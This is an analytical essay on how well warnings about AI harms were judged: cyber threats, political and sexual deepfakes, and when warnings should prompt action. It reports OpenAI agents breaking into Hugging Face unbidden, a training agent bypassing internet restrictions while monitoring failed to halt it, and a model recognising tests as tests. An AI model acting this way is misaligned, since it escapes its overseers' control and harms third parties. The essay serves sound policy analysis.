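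In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment covering the next two years. It predicted that AI would help attackers most with researching and deceiving their victims. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network after a break-in, and to give novices none. The whole assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society.

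The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, presented it at the centre's annual conference as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. It put more weight than the first assessment on AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it added that "technical surprise is likely."

### From espionage to Mythos

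Four months later, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and deceived the model about what the work was for. The model then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

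Outsiders can't check the percentages. The day after publication, the company also corrected its statement that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect the main finding, but the wrong number is easy to remember.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. But the testers had given the models access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

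AI's progress in hacking outpaced the institute's own estimates. In November 2025, the institute calculated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. An official planning a year ahead would have expected tasks nearly three times as long on the first estimate and nearly six times as long on the second. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. The institute couldn't tell by how much, because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, and it had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

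### The British judgements, one by one

The table compares the NCSC's main judgements with what had happened by December 2026. The percentages come from the official British scale.

| Judgement | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | | |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain (95–100%) | Plausible, but hard to check |
| Attackers will make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | No clear public case by then |
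| Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources will make sophisticated use of it | Highly likely (80–90%) | Partly wrong |
| **May 2025** | | |
| The most significant development will be AI help in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely (80–90%) | Right |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Arguably happened in 2026 |
| All defenders will have access to AI by 2027 | Remote chance (0–5%) | Had not happened |
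| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Unsettled |
| There will be a technical surprise | Likely (55–75%) | Happened |

The centre was most certain that attacks would become more frequent and more severe, which is also the hardest of its judgements to check. In its annual reviews, it counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, which fits the prediction. But ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports only 80 for the year to August 2026, when AI models were far better at hacking. Unless the centre changed what it counts, something other than AI must explain most of the change. In its first assessment, the centre had said that an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate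 that attackers were using AI effectively. These are poor indicators because they rise and fall for many other reasons.

The centre was partly wrong about who would benefit, because it thought attackers would need good data to train their own AI for sophisticated work. The espionage group did have state backing, but it used a commercial tool that anybody could subscribe to. Anthropic had already reported that summer that a criminal had used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The centre had partly allowed for this. In January 2024 it saw a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and by May 2025 it expected most groups to use commercial or open models.

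Whether fully automated attacks have happened depends on definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge, which seems more automated than anything the centre had in mind. Someone could object that this wasn't "advanced", or that an attack needs an attacker who intends it. Even if it counts, one case doesn't prove that an estimate of about 30 per cent was bad. The next sentence of the assessment is harder to defend. In it, the centre wrote, with no probability word, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", and a reader could easily have taken that as a fact.

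The centre was right about technical surprise, but it could hardly have been wrong, since it didn't define a surprise. The earlier assumption of no breakthrough has a similar weakness. Models that reason at length before answering emerged in late 2024, and AISI dates the faster growth in hacking ability from then. These models may not have been "transformative" by the centre's definition, but they undermined several of its judgements. If the centre had named results that would make the assessment out of date, readers would have known when to stop relying on it.

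In January 2024, the centre expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, and that broad judgement has held up well. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the centre had seen AI used in real attacks by its 2026 review, but none of that use had enabled a new class of attack.

### Senator Warner's account

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command.

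AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gives a more limited account from an unnamed US official. In tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment, so the public has one second-hand account and one from an anonymous source. Both support the conclusion that Mythos quickly found flaws in some very well-protected systems, but only Warner's supports the conclusion that it got into nearly all of them.

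The story became less accurate as it spread. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that The Economist quoted Warner correctly, but social media users then turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that leaving out caveats had been a mistake and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Warner had been arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, and an account with those caveats would have supported that argument nearly as well.

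Probability words can change in the same way. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the centre judged in November 2026 that AI-powered malware will "likely" be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* quotes "highly likely", a higher band on the official scale, and refers to an attack on the UK, with infrastructure as the area at risk.

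More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives questioned how special Mythos was, writing to the US government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. This makes a warning about Mythos alone too narrow and the general danger more urgent, because withholding one model does not protect people from the others.

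### How much time defenders had

The 2018 report came seven and a half years before the espionage campaign, the first British assessment about 20 months before, and the second four months before. The earliest warning was also the vaguest, but that mattered less in this case because all three pointed to much the same precautions, such as installing security updates promptly and checking who is logging in. Anyone who took them in 2018 would also have been safer from ordinary criminals.

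Many organisations were still vulnerable to familiar attacks. According to ITPro, 88 per cent of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's 2026 review began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But certificates under the government's basic security scheme rose by almost 20 per cent in a year, and enrolment in a free service that alerts organisations to attacks rose by 52 per cent.

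Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave some defenders more specific warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations received the model so that they could repair their systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not receive it, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The US export order in June then cut off the UK AI Security Institute's access, but the institute was testing a Mythos model again by late July.

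On 22 June, the Five Eyes agencies warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). An open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's was available about five months after Anthropic's announcement. In their 2018 ransomware scenario, Brundage and colleagues had imagined criminals getting such tools a year or two after large companies did. The NCSC had earlier predicted gradual improvement, but by December it had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

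### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

Warnings about political fakes have mostly erred in the other direction. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. The company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse.

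In August 2019, two Brown University graduates released their own copy of GPT-2, the same size as the full model, and estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

No flood of machine-written propaganda followed the full release of GPT-2, which is fairly good evidence that delaying the release had not prevented one. The model's text became incoherent too often to be much use to propagandists, who could hire people to write more convincingly.

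The warning was still right about language models in general. Websites full of machine-written news appeared in large numbers in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so anyone who took OpenAI's warning seriously had about four years to prepare. Developers learned from the episode how to release a model in stages. Critics have also cited it as a false alarm by an AI company to argue against later warnings about much more capable models.

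### The elections of 2024

Brundage and colleagues had listed faked videos and targeted propaganda among the threats to democratic debate. Such warnings multiplied as 2024 approached, with elections due in countries with about half the world's population. The NCSC's 2023 review identified the next British general election as the first to take place amid significant advances in AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The UK government's October 2023 paper listed mass disinformation first among the existing risks that could grow. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

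Warnings about fakes in elections were specific about timing because the election dates were known. But few people said how many votes they expected fakes to change, or what result would show they had been wrong.

Fakes did appear, including the robocall in President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. But the studies that followed found far fewer than people had feared, and little sign that they mattered:

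- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.
- Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British campaign and 11 during the French and European ones. They found no evidence that any of them had changed a result.
- Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of extinction forecasts, examined 78 cases from around the world. In half of them nobody was trying to deceive voters, and the deceptive ones would mostly have been cheap to make without AI.

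All three counts cover only the fakes that somebody recognised. Fluent machine-written text looks like any other text, so its covert use could have been much more common than the counts suggest. The Turing Institute's researchers also found people wondering whether genuine recordings were fake, which is damaging even if it changes no votes. But if AI fakes had swung a national election by several points, researchers would probably have found signs of it in at least one of these studies.

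Defenders may deserve some of the credit. Within weeks of the New Hampshire call, the US communications regulator declared that the law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. The ruling and the fine may have deterred others from making similar calls, but they can't explain why fakes had so little effect on social media, where rules were looser and enforcement was patchy.

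The evidence since then is mixed. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a faked news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily. In December 2025, researchers reported in *Nature* that conversations with a chatbot could change voters' preferences by more than political advertisements usually do. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

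Those people had agreed to take part in a study. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk politics with its chatbot, and that may be the hard part. In January 2026, another group of researchers warned in *Science* that large numbers of AI-run accounts could soon pose as communities of ordinary people, which would be one way to reach voters who haven't chosen to talk to a chatbot. The limited harm seen in 2024 is weak evidence against this warning, because the models of 2024 were much worse at running accounts without help.

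### Sexual images

In December 2017, the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos with free software. Reddit banned the forum devoted to such videos in February 2018, the same month that Brundage and colleagues published their report. The report's summary mentions manipulated videos as a political threat but not the sexual ones that people were already making.

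Better warnings followed quickly. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornography made without consent. All the victims on the pornographic sites it examined were women. That June, the law professor Danielle Citron told a congressional committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose opponents had targeted her with a faked sex video. The committee was mainly interested in elections and national security. In the same month, an app called DeepNude let users create fake nude images from photographs of women. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating.

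These warnings identified the victims, the method and the way the tools were spreading, which is about as specific as a strategic warning can be. They came too late for the first victims, but years before most of the later ones. By mid-2020, users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made and shared fake nude images of more than 100,000 women. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of a good image generator, which people soon adapted. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew were passing around fake nude pictures of them. A 2025 study by Oxford researchers found nearly 35,000 add-ons for making images of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the people they depicted were women.

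Even so, most of this happened on specialised sites and in private messages until the end of 2025. Then users of X, one of the world's largest social networks, began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit ones, and it could not check whether each person had consented. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, but even a much lower figure would be enormous.

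In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy" setting to its video generator, and a journalist at The Verge found that it produced a topless video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. This direct warning came almost five months before the scandal, which gave xAI ample time to change its software. Once governments reacted in January 2026, xAI restricted the feature within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

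Legislators had acted before the Grok scandal, but slowly and mostly against people who shared faked intimate images. Virginia extended its law on intimate pictures to faked ones in 2019. In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate image became a specific offence in January 2024. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing one a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Britain's Parliament passed a law against creating them in June 2025, but the government did not bring it into force until February 2026, after the scandal had begun.

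### Where the errors lay

| | Hacking | Political fakes | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Underestimated in 2024 and 2025 | Overestimated for GPT-2, roughly right for 2024 | Plain from the start |
| Spread | Attackers needed less expertise and data than expected | Roughly right | Underestimated outside a small group of experts |
| Motives | Roughly right | Overestimated, or too weak to matter | Plain from the start, but given little weight |
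| Defences | Slower to improve than advisers had urged | Voters were harder to sway than feared | Laws and safeguards arrived years late |

People misjudged AI's capabilities most in hacking, where forecasters also misjudged scores on the Cybench test. By 2024, people were roughly right about what political fakes the technology could make, but they overestimated the effect a fake could have. For fake sexual images, hardly any of the important facts were in doubt after 2019, so better forecasting would have added little.

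Much of the difference comes from what an abuser still needs besides the AI. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a photograph and somewhere to post the result. A hacker needs a vulnerable computer, and there are many. Someone who wants to steal an election has to reach many voters, change their minds and hope that the result is close. An improvement in AI removes one obstacle in each case, but several remain for the person trying to steal an election. An analyst could have worked this out in 2018 without knowing how fast AI would improve.

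The warning about sexual deepfakes was better founded than the one about election deepfakes but got less attention, perhaps partly because of who was at risk. Election deepfakes threaten the people who commission assessments, whereas the victims of sexual deepfakes were mostly women and girls with no official role. However, elections would also deserve priority because more people depend on them.

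### Allowing for hindsight

These cases are well known because something notable came of them, so they are a poor sample of all warnings about AI. The 2018 report looks better when judged by its pages on hacking than by its robot assassin, so a fair assessment should score everything in it. At least three of the eight digital threats it lists have clearly arrived: tailored phishing, automated searches for software flaws and more sophisticated automated hacking. Others, such as crowds of AI agents that imitate human visitors to overwhelm a website, are harder to score because the report set no threshold for them.

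A full score would also include harms that none of the listed warners were looking for. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out accidents and considered only people who intend harm. The British assessments were likewise organised around types of attacker, from hostile states to novice criminals. As late as November 2026, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. That may well be true, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not belong to a hostile actor. Other researchers had warned of AI systems that cause harm nobody intended, but not in the documents that a network's defenders were likely to read.

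The NCSC could make its new judgements about 2028 easier to check. "AI-powered ransomware" could mean software that a model helped to write, which criminals may already use, or software that makes its own decisions inside a hospital's network. If the centre stated now which it meant and how investigators would recognise it, people could judge in 2028 whether the warning was right without arguing over what the warning meant.

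## When should a warning lead to action, and why are warnings ignored?

Even when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives a clear warning about 2028, a hospital or a water company has to decide now whether to spend money preparing. The money may be wasted, but doing nothing risks a much larger loss. Economists and weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, but it doesn't explain why people who believe a warning so often fail to act on it.

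### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would prevent a share r of that loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, but somebody has to pay C. The precaution is worth buying if:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, so the rule is to act when:

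p > C/(rL)

Take the imaginary attack on a city's water supply, which had a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year. Suppose that it would do $50 million of damage and that a new control system costs $2 million.

| | System prevents the whole loss (r = 1) | System prevents 30% of it (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the system | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss with the system | $0 | $3.5 million |
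| Expected loss plus the cost of the system | $2 million | $5.5 million |
| Probability above which the system pays | 4% | About 13% |

At a probability of 10 per cent, the company should buy the system if it would stop all the damage, but not if it would stop only 30 per cent. A warning that gives only the probability is therefore incomplete. Davis wanted analysts to list the possible responses to a danger, with the costs and benefits of each, and leave the choice to officials.

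The company doesn't need an exact probability. The rough inputs to the water example were consistent with anything from 4 to 20 per cent. The perfect system is worth buying across almost all of that range, so the company has little reason to debate the estimate. But the decision on the weaker system depends on whether the true figure is above or below 13 per cent, so in that case the company has good reason to debate it.

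A company and its government can also reach different answers without either making a mistake. If customers and hospitals would bear $40 million of the damage, the company stands to lose only $10 million. Its threshold for the perfect system is then 20 per cent, while the threshold for the city as a whole is still 4 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, the company will keep its old system unless the government compels it to switch, pays it to, or makes it liable for the rest of the damage.

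The rule works best for losses that people can recover from. Under it, a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion counts as no worse than a certain loss of $50 million, but a city that could survive losing $50 million might not survive losing $5 billion. It would be sensible to pay more than the rule allows to avoid ruin, which is why people buy insurance. A precaution's other benefits also lower the threshold for taking it. If the weaker control system would save the company $1.5 million in repairs anyway, its net cost is $500,000 and its threshold falls from 13 to about 3 per cent.

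### Waiting for more information

The company's third choice is to investigate first. Suppose an investigation could establish for certain whether the attack is coming. The company would then buy the perfect system only in the one case in ten when it is, so it would spend an average of $200,000 on the system. Buying the system immediately costs $2 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1.8 million for the investigation.

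That assumes the attackers wait too. Let q be the chance that an attack, if one is coming, arrives before the company has both the answer and a working system. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is:

0.1 × (50q + 2(1 − q)) = 0.2 + 4.8q

This reaches $2 million when q, the chance of being too late, is 37.5 per cent. If q is higher, the company should buy the system now. Real investigations seldom give certain answers, so the true limit is lower. When a system takes 18 months to install, q may already be high before the investigation starts.

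Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A study that might move the estimate from 10 to 8 per cent would be useless to a company that would buy the perfect system at either figure. The company could also reduce q cheaply by paying for the design and permits now, so that it could install the system faster once the answer came.

### What false alarms do to trust

When a company acts on every warning of a 10 per cent chance of harm, nothing will happen about nine times out of ten. These false alarms aren't errors, because the company's rule was to act on every such warning. But people who receive the warnings may stop listening, and that can be reasonable.

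Suppose a minister doesn't know whether an agency is good or poor, and thinks the two equally likely. Harm follows 10 per cent of a good agency's warnings and 1 per cent of a poor one's, so the chance that harm follows the first warning is 5.5 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking whenever that chance is above 4 per cent, the minister should act. After eight warnings with no harm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the agency is good to 32 per cent, and the chance that harm follows the next warning to 3.9 per cent. The minister should then ignore the ninth warning, even though there is a 43 per cent chance that no harm would follow eight warnings in a row from a good agency.

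Evidence from natural disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who surveyed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated. Perhaps people still trust hurricane forecasts after a false alarm because they can see on television that the storm was real and hit somewhere else.

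False alarms can make governments less willing to believe one another's warnings. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) note in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* that Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms about Russia. Western governments therefore hesitated to believe its account of Russian intentions in 2008, the year Russia invaded.

Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Most people who fear such disasters think they are more likely a few years away. If neither has happened by May 2027, critics will probably count his warning as a false alarm. But they won't be able to say how much credibility Christiano should lose, because a "reasonable chance"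 could mean 5 per cent or 40.

An agency can protect itself by putting probabilities on its warnings and publishing its track record. If harm has followed about one in ten of its 10 per cent warnings, a minister has no reason to fault it for the others. It can also match the response to the strength of the warning, asking people only to check their backups when the warning is weak and to shut down a network when it is strong.

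### The warning paradox

A warning can look false afterwards because people heeded it and their precautions worked. If a minister acts on eight warnings and no harm follows, the minister may lose faith in the agency that issued them, even though every warning could have been correct. The absence of harm is fair evidence against the agency only when nobody acted on the warning or the precautions could not have worked.

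Davis counts the American success in defusing preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s as good warning, though nobody can prove that a war would otherwise have followed.

The year 2000 bug is a better case to learn from, because some people ignored the warning. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a fraud. But countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had done much less, also had few serious failures. Some of the spending was therefore probably unnecessary, but not all of it, because those countries also used software that others had repaired.

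Such comparisons are easier to arrange for AI-enabled hacking. Defenders can log the attacks that a new precaution blocks, and compare organisations that adopted it with similar ones that did not. They need to start collecting data before the precaution is introduced so that they have a baseline.

### Given, received and believed

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best-known example of a warning that failed even though many officials believed it. Davis reads the public record as showing that intelligence agencies had told officials clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was likely and becoming more so. Government and independent studies had begun to recommend stricter screening of air passengers, more cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement, and tighter enforcement of immigration law, but the government did not take measures that matched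 the threat.

Davis's explanation is what some observers call "inconvenient warning". Officials accepted the judgement but were less committed to it than they might have been had they reached it themselves. Acting would have meant spending money, annoying travellers, offending interest groups and encroaching on several agencies' responsibilities. These burdens were certain and immediate, and would have fallen on people who could complain.

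Under the cost-loss rule, the potential loss was so large that even a modest probability justified a great deal of spending. But nobody knew the value of r for any particular measure, which may be another part of the explanation. Enforcing the existing screening rules more strictly, for example, might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules allowed passengers to carry short knives. The right precaution is much easier to name now than it was that summer.

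Davis would involve the officials who would have to act in every stage of the work, from choosing the subjects to watching the indicators, so that they would see their own reasoning in the warning. His evidence includes complaints from officials before 2001. Some said that the people who wrote the warnings had little idea how wrenching it would be to move resources. Another was indignant that agencies seemed to issue warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. The weekly council on AI that the former head of CISA has proposed could develop the same habit.

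Closeness between analysts and officials can make officials act on a warning, but it doesn't make the warning right. The risk is that officials will shape the analysis to suit their policies. Davis acknowledges this, and adds that his model, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, may be romanticised. He published the paper in January 2003. Two months later, Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons that the committee had wrongly judged to exist.

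### Proctor's principles

In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) identifies seven principles that run through the literature on warning and the views of its practitioners. Warning counteracts surprise. It requires a mindset that focuses more on what is possible than on what is probable. It must give decision-makers time to decide and act. It covers all the work from identifying threats to sorting and tracking them. It is an explicit communication, it is meant to persuade decision-makers and prompt particular decisions, and it depends on the relationship between intelligence and policy.

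Proctor also divides warning into four functions. Applied to AI agents that break into other people's systems, exploratory warning would mean noticing that this could happen and telling budget planners. Transition warning would mean tracking the danger closely enough to tell them when to put a plan into effect. Dynamic warning would help defenders move people and resources during a crisis. Explicit warning means making sure somebody with the authority to act has received the message and found it persuasive.

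He would drop the terms "strategic" and "tactical" warning. He has a point, because some warnings fit neither term. In June 2026, for example, the Five Eyes agencies announced that AI would probably raise cyber risk within months. They didn't name a specific incident or describe a distant trend. But the terms are still useful for distinguishing preparation from the search for a particular plot.

Practitioners agree on these principles, but that doesn't show that the principles work. Two of them also conflict with good estimation. An analyst who is supposed to persuade has a reason to call a 10 per cent chance "likely", and one who concentrates on possibilities may never supply the probability that the cost-loss rule needs. Ikani and colleagues insist that analysts should not exaggerate their confidence to be more persuasive. Their example is the CIA director George Tenet, who told President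 Bush that the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a "slam dunk".

### Should they have been surprised?

Ikani and colleagues propose a test that separates whether someone was surprised by a disaster from whether they were at fault. After a disaster, people tend to assume that anyone who was surprised must have been at fault. The researchers based the test on six cases, from the Rwandan genocide of 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014, and more than 170 interviews.

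An investigator first asks how surprised people were. In a perfect surprise, nobody had considered the threat. In a significant surprise, people had considered it but thought it impossible or very unlikely. In a partial surprise, they had thought it possible but unlikely. The investigator also asks which features of the event were surprising and who in the government was surprised, because a junior analyst may have expected an event that surprised a minister.

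The next step is to judge how analysts and decision-makers performed. Analysts should have been accurate, timely and convincing. Decision-makers should have paid attention, been open to unwelcome claims and accepted well-founded analysis. A failure can be excusable if the case was difficult, if expertise or resources were lacking, or if the political environment was full of other crises. For example, experts had long known that Tunisia and Egypt were unstable, but nobody could have predicted that one street vendor's suicide would set off uprisings across the region.

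The test helps protect against hindsight, but it would miss the main failure of 2001. Ikani and colleagues leave the choice of priorities to politicians, so they expect decision-makers to accept good analysis but not necessarily to act on it. On Davis's reading, the officials of 2001 did accept the analysis. An investigator who criticises them for doing too little has to compare the costs and likely effects of the measures they could have taken.

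### Thresholds agreed in advance

One way to keep a warning that people believe from being ignored is to decide on the response before the warning arrives. AI companies do this with if-then commitments, which say that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents these commitments as a partial way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's: rules written too early may be ill-conceived, but properly understanding the risks could take decades.

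OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". The company promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development. A test result that meets either threshold therefore obliges the company to act, and people who want to launch the product can no longer argue from scratch about whether the result matters.

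Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have made similar commitments. Each company defines levels of risk, including at least one higher than its models have reached, and describes the safeguards each level will require. It must not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. The company chooses the levels itself, but if it changes them, it has to record why and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the EU rules and California's law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the risk that models used only inside the company will get around oversight.

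A company can change its own thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI updated its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The least careful company could then set the standard for the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use.

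Some revision of these commitments is healthy. Karnofsky compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggests that critics should look less at how rigorous the first version is and more at how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. The timing of a revision also seems relevant. A company that rewrites a threshold two years before any model approaches it is probably learning, but one that rewrites it in the month a model reaches it may be trying to avoid its commitment.

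People can also miss a threshold. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model may pass the threshold before any test shows it. Measurements can be too rough as well. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its own policy for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's estimate of that acceleration has such a wide range that people could argue about whether almost any threshold has been crossed.

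### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, a safety threshold worked as intended, prompting action before there was proof that a model had met it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks and tighten its safeguards.

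Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a reasonable motive for the rewrite, but the timing was awkward, as described above. OpenAI later released Astra even though, Rodriguez reports, safety testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests.

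The precautions were expensive, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much compute the monitoring alone requires. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and supported this view with a 186-page risk report. The two companies had similar technology but reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders had no common threshold for judging them.

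OpenAI's new procedures were soon tested. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were to pause the training run immediately.

On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the new procedures covered this run, the company missed its own deadline by roughly two hours.

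After stopping the one run, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, once it had fixed the gap and tested its systems again. In November it said that a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The trigger in September was the discovery that this assumption was false. Whether a model has reached the internet is much easier to determine than whether its hacking ability is "Critical", and nobody could plausibly reinterpret the answer. Companies would do well to write more thresholds like this.

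Under Ikani and colleagues' test, OpenAI could fairly be surprised by the route the agent took, but it should have expected an agent to look for one, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Lack of expertise is no excuse, since the company had the engineers and the recent experience to check the assumption before relying on it.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions). No threshold triggered the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if it was not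 satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

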